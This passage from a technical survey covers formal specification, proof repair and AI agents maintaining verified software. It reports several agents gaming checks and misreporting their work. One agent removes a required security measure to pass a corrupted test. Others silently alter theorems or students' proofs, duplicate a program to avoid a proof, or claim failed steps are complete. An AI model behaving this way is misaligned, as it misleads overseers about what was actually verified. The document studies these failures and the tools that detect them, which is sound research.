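| Client *b* can get the item | It claims that some run exists | Check that *b* never gets it, and hope TLC finds a counterexample |
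| The answer doesn't reveal the stock | It compares two runs | Model two shops side by side |
| Undo after delete restores the page | It spans more than one step | Keep a history in an extra variable |
| 95% of answers arrive within 5 ms | It concerns many runs and real time | Measure the program |

Probabilities belong in the last row. A model in which a message may be lost includes runs with and without the loss, but TLA+ cannot state that losses happen once in a thousand messages. Wayne also lists floating-point arithmetic and any limit in seconds. An extra counter can express "within ten steps", but a step in TLA+ has no duration.

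### Examples and broken programs

The simplest way to check a specification is to try it on cases with known answers. The shop's contract should accept a stock of 5 that becomes 4 and reject a stock of 5 that becomes 0. The line `ensures left >= 0` accepts both, so the second example shows that the line is too weak. Both kinds of example are necessary, because a contract that rejects everything would pass if the tests contained only wrong answers.

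Examples settled about two thirds of Rust-Prover's translated contracts, but they can miss many faults. Sosso and colleagues mention an earlier check of CLEVER by property-based testing, which tries a specification on many generated inputs. It flagged 18 of the 161 entries, mostly because their guarantees were too weak, but agents later found 80 faulty references.

Another way is to break the program on purpose and see whether the specification notices. Here are five changes to a correct shop that sells its one item and then refuses:

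| Changed program | Properties that fail |
|---|---|
| Refuses everyone | `HonestRefusal`, and the requirement that somebody buys |
| Sells without looking at the stock | `NoOversell` |
| Sells without reducing the stock | `Accounts` |
| Sells to one client and never answers the other | `Answered` |
| Always serves *a* before *b* | none |

Each of the four named properties catches a program that the other three miss, or that only the weaker requirement of a sale also catches. In the last row, the specification accepts a shop that always favours *a*, and somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable. People find such a question much easier to answer than "Is anything missing?", and an agent can generate hundreds of changed programs.

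### Two independent versions

If two people formalise the same requirement separately and the results disagree, at least one of them has misread it or the requirement is ambiguous. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) applies this idea to coding tasks whose tests contradict their description. Coding agents often cheat on such tasks instead of reporting the conflict. In one example, the agent removed a security measure that the description required it to preserve, in order to pass a corrupted test.

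SpecGuard works in three steps:

1. One agent reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes an executable Lean specification.
2. Another agent translates the tests into Lean, with instructions not to repair them.
3. A third connects the two, and Lean's kernel checks a proof that the specification fails one of the tests.

Biyani and Dvijotham corrupted the tests of real programming tasks and ran SpecGuard on them with several language models. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard proved a conflict in 51.1% of the corrupted tasks and wrongly found none in 8.1%. A panel of language models asked only for a judgment wrongly found none in 39.8%. SpecGuard raised more false alarms than the panel on sound tasks, 6.0% against 2.3%, and gave no verdict on about a third of the corrupted ones. Its detection rate was highest with Claude Fable 5, at 72.8%, including conflicts it showed by running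 the specification without a full proof.

A manual audit of 60 certificates found 52 faithful to the task. In the other eight, Lean had correctly checked the proof, but the formal statement mistranslated the task. The versions SpecGuard compares are also less independent than they look, because the same language model fills all three roles and may misread an ambiguous sentence the same way each time. When that happens, the versions agree and SpecGuard does not flag the error.

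### Translating back into prose

People who can't read Lean can still check a specification if a language model translates it back into prose and they compare the result with the original. This works only if neither translation hides an error. Experts judged that *LeanSide* (2026), a system that formalises students' proofs step by step, had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. The translation back into prose contributed to only four of these 40 errors, so most came from the translation into Lean.

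The rate is higher for incorrect steps because the system corrected some students' mistakes without reporting the change. In 12 cases a student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a matrix operation, and Lean rejected the faithful translation. The system then revised the translation until Lean accepted it, which removed the slip. Tolmach and Klaus give an example where the repair has a worse result. A translator received the false step "3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, so 3<sup>*x*+2</sup> = 51" (the right answer is 45) and declared *x* a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, so the false step gets a vacuous proof.

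The same thing happens in research mathematics. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked ChatGPT to translate an incorrect proof about a cubic polynomial into Lean, and it corrected the roots without saying so and returned a correct proof. They then compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, with its Lean version. One lemma assumes four extra derivatives of a function in the paper but five in the Lean code, so Lean has checked a weaker lemma. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that Lean has established the theorem. For software, a different proof of the same theorem is harmless, because customers only need the shop not to oversell, but a silent change to the theorem is not harmless. A loop that revises until Lean accepts the result can change the proof or the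 theorem.

### Whether specification is now the bottleneck

Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. This fits the results for single functions on CLEVER, where proving was rarely the main obstacle. The claim is premature for larger systems, because the best language models proved only about half of the hard targets in TLAPS-Bench and the larger programs in AutoSpec, even though these came with finished specifications.

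Opinions differ more on whether a specification is easier to get right than the program. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) reports de Moura's view that engineers' work may shift from reviewing code to writing and reviewing specifications. The best example is lean-zip, a compressor that agents rewrote repeatedly under a fixed round-trip theorem until it compressed 212 MB of test files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 for a Rust library. People could review the three-line theorem instead of every change.

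*The Specification Spectrum* makes the opposite argument, that a complete specification of a messy real application is often longer and harder to write than the application. Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) likewise rejects the idea that the specification documents people give to coding agents are simpler than the code. There are real cases of both. Success in compression can be defined briefly, but a payroll system has hundreds of rules and exceptions, and its specification needs them all. AutoSpec's specifications fall in between, at about half the length of the programs.

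Reviewing code doesn't avoid the problem, because a code reviewer has to compare the program with the same unwritten wishes and also find the programming errors. A short specification is clearly easier to read, but some specifications are short because they leave things out, and reading them closely doesn't reveal what is missing. For example, lean-zip's theorem leaves out the size of the compressed file.

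Adding more reviewers of the same kind helps little. Krentsel and colleagues point out that reviewing agents tend to miss the same omission when they all work from the same incomplete documents. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which language-model judges overlooked a quarter of the faults in Verus specifications. Better evidence comes from outside the documents, either from people who know what they want or from an existing program whose behaviour the new one must preserve. The existing program can contain bugs, but it also reflects many decisions that nobody would think to write down.

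CLEVER supports both sides of the argument. Half of its references were wrong, even though people had written them carefully for small, well-known exercises. But each reported error could be checked against a few sentences of English.

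## Keeping specification, proof and code in step as software changes

A correct specification becomes wrong when the requirements change. Suppose the shop decides to accept up to two back orders, which are sales of items that have not yet arrived, so its stock may now fall to −2. Somebody has to change the old minimum of 0 in the TLA+ model, the Dafny contract, the Lean theorem and the program.

### Two back orders

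The TLA+ model is a good place to start, because misunderstandings are easiest to fix there. The condition for a sale changes from `stock > 0` to `stock > -2`, and the invariant becomes `stock >= -2`.

It helps to change the condition first and run TLC with the old invariant. TLC should report a stock of −1 after both clients have bought, which confirms that the model takes back orders. The configuration also needs four clients. Two can only bring the stock from 1 to −1, so under the new invariant TLC would accept a model with no limit on back orders. A third client can bring the stock to −2, and a fourth tests that the shop then stops selling.

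The contract and the code come next:

```dafny
method Reserve(stock: int) returns (left: int)
  requires stock >= -2
  ensures left >= -2
  ensures stock > -2 ==> left == stock - 1
{
  if stock > -2 { left := stock - 1; } else { left := stock; }
}
```

Dafny then rechecks every method that calls `Reserve`. If one of them passes the result to `SellBatch`, which requires a stock of at least 0, Dafny rejects that call.

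In Lean, the new condition is added to the function, and the limit in both the assumption and the conclusion of its theorem changes from 0 to −2. The proof can stay as it is because `omega` redoes the arithmetic. The trace check needs no edit because it takes `Reserve` from the TLA+ model, but the tests that produce the logs need enough customers to reach the new limit.

| What somebody forgot to change | What happens |
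|---|---|
| Invariant in the TLA+ model | TLC reports a stock of −1 |
| Condition in the TLA+ model | TLC passes; the trace check rejects the first log with a back order |
| Number of clients in TLC | TLC passes without testing the limit |
| Dafny contract, or Dafny code | Dafny reports a guarantee that may not hold |
| Lean theorem | `omega` cannot prove the goal |
| Lean function | Lean accepts the new theorem about the old function |
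| Only the assumption of the Lean theorem | Lean accepts a theorem that doesn't apply once the stock is −1 |
| The running program | Every log fits the model; a test generated from the new model fails |

The tools miss several of these mistakes because the change loosens a rule. Stock that never falls below 0 also never falls below −2, so anything that obeyed the old rule obeys the new one. If the shop later stopped accepting back orders, the tools would catch code that still allowed them, but not an old, looser invariant left in place. The Dafny contract catches both kinds of mistake because its last line specifies the exact result.

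### Drift with and without a failed build

A separate TLA+ model can drift from its program for years without TLC reporting an error, because TLC checks only the model. Even etcd's old model, which was meant for trace validation, fell out of date. Such a model stays current only if trace validation runs after every change and somebody acts on the result.

Ordinary tests can become outdated along with the code and still pass. In *Who Keeps the Spec Honest?*, the Java developer Eisele (2026) describes a shopping-cart policy built with IBM's coding agent Bob. Eisele changed a period in the design from 30 days to 90, but the code still used 30 days, and the old tests passed because they checked for 30. Every requirement ID was still linked, so checking the links would not have revealed the mismatch either.

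*Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java* (Eisele, 2026) puts lasting rules into the build, because the next agent may never read the conversation that produced the code. Its example is a shop much like the one here, with Java tests, a TLA+ model and a Lean proof. One test runs the stock arithmetic on a thousand generated values from 0 to 10,000 and checks that the result is never negative. After the back-order change, the result would be negative only for a stock of exactly 0, so the test would fail only if 0 was among the generated values. Even with a corrected limit on the result, the test would never cover a shop that already owes items, because the generated values are never negative. No tool compares the Java code with the formal definitions, so Eisele still has to check that the two match after each change.

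In *From Reading Code to Reading Spec*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) have language models maintain code through a structured description in ordinary language. They test the description by rebuilding the source code from it alone, and each later change updates both the description and the code. This prevents the description from becoming outdated, but an agent that misunderstands a request can write the same mistake into both.

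A proof about the code itself usually fails when the code changes, so the mismatch is hard to overlook. But someone then has to repair the proof, and the repair can change what it proves. In *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) report that this happened in their own project, a controller for two connected water tanks. They started with nine files and ten unfinished proofs, used ChatGPT to look for the missing arguments, and ended with 16 files that Isabelle accepted without placeholders or added axioms.

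A comparison with the original outline showed that 16 of the 100 original declarations had changed. The main theorem was supposed to establish four requirements, but it now assumed three of them. A full tank no longer violated the safety requirement, because a < had become ≤. Some of the other changes were improvements, such as adding a missing definition. No single edit looked alarming, and Isabelle correctly accepted each version, because it checks proofs and has no record of what the project set out to prove.

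### Why small edits break proofs

A proof can break even when the program behaves exactly as before. Suppose a programmer tidies up the shop by moving the body of `reserve` into a helper:

```lean
def sellOne (stock : Int) : Int :=
  if stock > -2 then stock - 1 else stock

def reserve (stock : Int) : Int := sellOne stock
```

The theorem is still true, but its proof fails. `unfold reserve` now exposes only a call to `sellOne`, leaving no `if` for `split` to act on. Writing `unfold reserve sellOne` instead repairs the proof.

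*How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (Mandiga and Li, 2026) measures how often refactoring breaks existing proofs. Mandiga and Li made 458 edits to small Lean programs from the VERINA benchmark, proved in Lean that the old and new versions always return the same result, and rechecked the existing proofs without altering them. When an edit moved all or part of a function into a helper, only 4.3% of the proofs supplied with the benchmark still passed, along with 13% to 27% of those written by three specialised language models. The supplied proofs cover only simple tasks, and people wrote them to show that the tasks were sound, not to withstand changes.

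Most of the broken proofs needed only a small fix. Adding the helper's name repaired 51 of the 54 supplied proofs tested this way, and 58 of the 85 written by the models. No style of proof worked after every kind of edit, though. Proofs that spelled out the function's body usually still worked when an edit introduced a helper, but failed when an edit rewrote the body, for instance by inverting a condition.

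Proofs that rely on a solver are fragile in a different way. A solver searches by rules of thumb, so an irrelevant change can redirect the search. Lean's developers recall that proofs using the solver Z3 were too brittle under minor code edits for verifying whole programs, though they are comparing Z3 with their own product.

A new version of a verification tool can break proofs even when the code has not changed. Over six months, the engineers verifying the memory manager of the operating system Asterinas had to adapt their work to new versions of Verus eight times, as Liu, Wang and colleagues report in *KVerus* (2026). Newer versions of Verus also require a `decreases` line in places where older ones did not. An earlier proof-writing system solved 234 of 313 tasks with the March 2025 release of Verus, but only 178 with the August 2025 release. KVerus, which looks up the current Verus documentation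 while it works, solved 254 tasks with the March release and 251 with the August release, using the same language model.

### How well agents mend them

Reports from 2026 suggest that agents quickly became good at repairing proofs. In February, *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) described repair as slow and said that fixing one error often introduced another. The agent could edit files and run the compiler, but it couldn't see the open goals inside a proof. It also sometimes changed statements to make them easier to prove, without saying so.

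By July 2026, Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou were using agents to prove that compiled Ethereum programs refine readable specifications (*Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*). One proof took eighteen hours. After the source code changed, an agent repaired the proof in under two hours from a single prompt, probably because much of it still applied.

The back-order change needs a new invariant as well as a repaired proof. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes a similar but larger case in a verified garbage collector (a program that frees unused memory). A change to the collector's C code made the old invariant false. The agent Codex helped repair the model and the proofs, but under close human supervision.

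*Lean Pool* (2026) reports the largest number of repairs, in an archive of formal mathematics that AI maintains. Upgrading 191 projects to a new version of Lean led to 97 repair jobs for agents, of which 95 succeeded. After more work by agents, the repaired projects built together. *Lean Pool* notes that a successful build doesn't show that every statement still means what it meant before the upgrade.

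Benchmarks of proof repair mostly measure a narrower task than updating proofs as software changes. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) tests whether a model can fix a failed Lean proof in one attempt. The 32-billion-parameter version of Goedel-Prover-V2, a specialised model, repaired 26.8% of the proofs. The 8-billion-parameter version repaired 15.5%, which rose to 34.6% after training on such repairs. An agent that can retry should do much better.

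In *BlueprintRepair*, Khrulev (2026) deliberately broke 142 proof plans and compared ways of editing them. The most restrictive method allows the model only ten kinds of local edit, none of which can alter the target theorem. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this method solved nearly as many of the local failures as free editing did. Free patches cost 1.3 times as much per solved task as the restricted edits, and complete rewrites cost about twice as much.

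None of these benchmarks follows a verified program through a series of changing requirements. Ye and colleagues list incremental maintenance as a direction for future work on Vero.

### Agents that build on their own code

Such a test exists for ordinary code without proofs. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave nine language models 69 tasks of five to 15 steps each. Each step is a request involving hours of work and starts from the code the agent left after the previous step. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8% of the individual steps but completing every step in only 18.5% of its runs. For 38 of the tasks, no model ever completed every step.

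Mistakes in one step carried over into later steps. Across all models, a step succeeded 70.2% of the time after a passed step and 14.1% of the time after a failed one. Some of that difference arises because hard tasks tend to have many hard steps.

Agents rarely ran out of time. In 52% of the failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. Many agents had stopped when their own tests passed, but those tests contained the same misreading of the requirements as the code. In successful runs, agents more often compared the program with something independent, such as an official test suite or the original application.

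The back-order change most resembles the benchmark's version upgrades, in which each step alters some of the behaviour that an earlier step required. These were the hardest tasks, with an average success rate of 2.9% across all models. The rate was 15.0% for making code faster and 13.9% for moving it to newer frameworks, both of which should leave behaviour mostly the same. The tasks differ in other ways too, but a change is certainly easier to check when the new program's results can be compared with the old one's.

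### Lean Squad

In *Lean Squad*, Don Syme (2026) of GitHub Next describes an attempt to automate the upkeep of formal specifications inside the repository. Agents study a codebase, write specifications for it and prove theorems in Lean, with almost no human work. On three real codebases they produced more than 1,200 theorems, and they found real bugs in a drone's autopilot.

The bugs are better evidence than the number of theorems, because a Lean theorem about a program in another language is about a Lean version of that program. Automation in the repository can update the Lean version after each code change, an advantage over a TLA+ model that nobody maintains. But unless something also compares the Lean version with the code, as the CPython project does, an agent can update the Lean version incorrectly and still prove all the theorems.

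### The old version as the specification

Refactoring, optimisation and translation are supposed to leave behaviour unchanged, so the old version of the code serves as the specification for the new one, as in the plan for optimising lean-zip.

The largest example is Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, a translation of 1,276 statements from Rocq to Lean. They come from *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on functional programming and proofs about programs. The work on each statement went as follows:

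1. A conventional program derives from the Rocq source the theorem that a correct translation has to satisfy.
2. An agent writes the translation in Lean.
3. An import tool converts the Lean text back into Rocq, so that both versions are in one language.
4. The agent proves in Rocq that the two versions correspond, and a grader checks the proof, its theorem and its assumptions.

Defining "correspond" was tricky. Two data types correspond if functions convert each into the other and back without loss, but this test is far too weak for statements. Any two true statements would pass it, so "1 = 1" would count as an acceptable translation of "this compiler is correct", provided the compiler is correct. The generated theorems therefore also require the parts of the two statements to match.

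Agents completed 1,237 of the statements, or 97%, on their own. The other 39 were held up by six very hard ones. People solved those six in about 15 hours, and the agents then finished the rest. Theorem Labs estimates that the whole job would have taken people 2.75 years. No agent succeeded when it had to handle more than nine dependencies at once, so each one received finished translations of everything its statement relied on. The proofs for the 6,000 lines of Rocq are about 215,000 lines long.

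People had to review the program that generates the theorems, but not 1,276 separate specifications. This approach works for any change that preserves behaviour, but it also preserves the old version's mistakes.

The old version is useful even when behaviour has to change a little. If `reserveOld` is the shop's function before the back-order change, this theorem limits the difference to the two cases that were meant to change:

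```lean
theorem only_back_orders (stock : Int)
    (h : stock ≠ 0 ∧ stock ≠ -1) :
    reserve stock = reserveOld stock := by
  unfold reserve reserveOld
  split <;> split <;> omega
```

An agent that changed anything else about `reserve` by accident could not prove it.

### Who may change a specification

Frozen files and merge gates suit tasks in which the theorem should stay the same. The back-order change has to alter the theorem, so somebody needs the authority to approve that edit without lifting the other restrictions.

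Woodcock and colleagues give each repair task its own contract, a file that lists what the agent may edit. Their tool CAPRI accepts a change only if Isabelle accepts the result and the edits stay within the contract. For the shop, the contract could let the agent edit only the invariant and the condition for a sale. In a test, CAPRI rejected a theorem that they had deliberately weakened until it was trivial, although Isabelle accepted it. They then rebuilt the water-tank project under such contracts and finished all ten proofs within the original nine files. CAPRI can't check whether a permitted edit is a good one. Woodcock and colleagues also have yet to prove that the controller's actual steps produce the behaviour that the final theorem assumes.

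*Event-B Agent* (2026) restricts the kind of change as well as its location. The agent repairs models and proofs together, but only by choosing from a list of operations, such as strengthening an invariant. After each change to the model, the system replays all the proofs.

The agents working on the xv6 proofs have much more freedom. According to *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, many agents work in parallel and may edit the specifications of individual functions. An automatic job continuously checks the proof of the main theorem, and Rocq rejects the proof if two of these specifications don't fit together. This freedom is reasonable because an inner specification is only a step towards the main theorem. People need to guard the main theorem, the definitions it uses and the list of axioms.

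Reviewers can easily miss a changed definition. If an agent changed a constant `minStock` from 0 to −2, every theorem that refers to it would guarantee less, even though the theorem's text would stay the same. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this problem. When a person approves a Lean statement, the tool stores a fingerprint of the statement and of every definition in the project that it depends on, computed after Lean expands the notation. If the statement or any of those definitions changes, the approval lapses.

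In a test on 229 revisions of files in Mathlib, which assumed that all 12,898 theorems in them had been approved, the tool flagged 118 theorems for a new review. Comparing the text of the statements would have missed 78 of those and led to 54 unnecessary reviews. The tool also flagged 26 theorems that stated the same facts as before, because a definition they used had been written differently without changing its meaning.

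Che and colleagues also let reviewers lock statements. No altered statement got past the lock in 344 runs with the model Qwen3.5-122B, including some with false theorems that the agent could prove only by changing them.

The tool can also test a statement, for example by dropping an assumption and searching for a counterexample. Most of the statements these tests flagged were wrong, but the tests caught only 5% to 8% of all the wrong statements. A person still has to judge whether −2 is the right limit.

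### What unread proofs cost

The agents produced 1.6 million lines of Rocq for xv6. The team considers most of it irrelevant as long as Rocq accepts it and it proves the main theorem. This is right as far as trust goes, but someone may have to repair those lines when the kernel next changes.

Arnaud Spiwack had an agent write a small SAT solver and its proofs in Rocq. A SAT solver decides whether a logical formula can be made true. In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026) found the agent very effective at maintenance, since it could carry a small change in the code through all the affected proofs. But it also tried many tricks, including altering the specification, and once duplicated the entire program to avoid proving that a refactoring was correct. Spiwack advises keeping the statements that matter apart from the long proofs, because a changed line is easy to overlook among thousands.

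One proof file grew to more than 7,000 lines, and Spiwack doesn't know what is in it. When a proof took a long time, Spiwack couldn't tell whether the agent was lost or the proofs were badly organised, and so couldn't write tactics that might have made them cheaper to generate. The work usually used up a week's token allowance in under two days. Spiwack guesses that the proofs cost roughly a hundred times as much to generate as the program. This was one small project, but the problem is probably worse in larger ones.

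After a change, a team can in principle discard an unread proof and generate a new one from the theorem, much as it would recompile code, but an agent may need hours and may fail, whereas a compiler takes seconds or minutes and almost always succeeds. A team with a million lines of unread proof therefore depends on a language model that can repair them, at whatever price is charged that year. People who work in a badly organised proof notice the trouble and tidy it up. Spiwack observes that agents need small, well-separated pieces about as much as people do, but they don't complain when they lack them, so the team sees the problem only as a higher bill.
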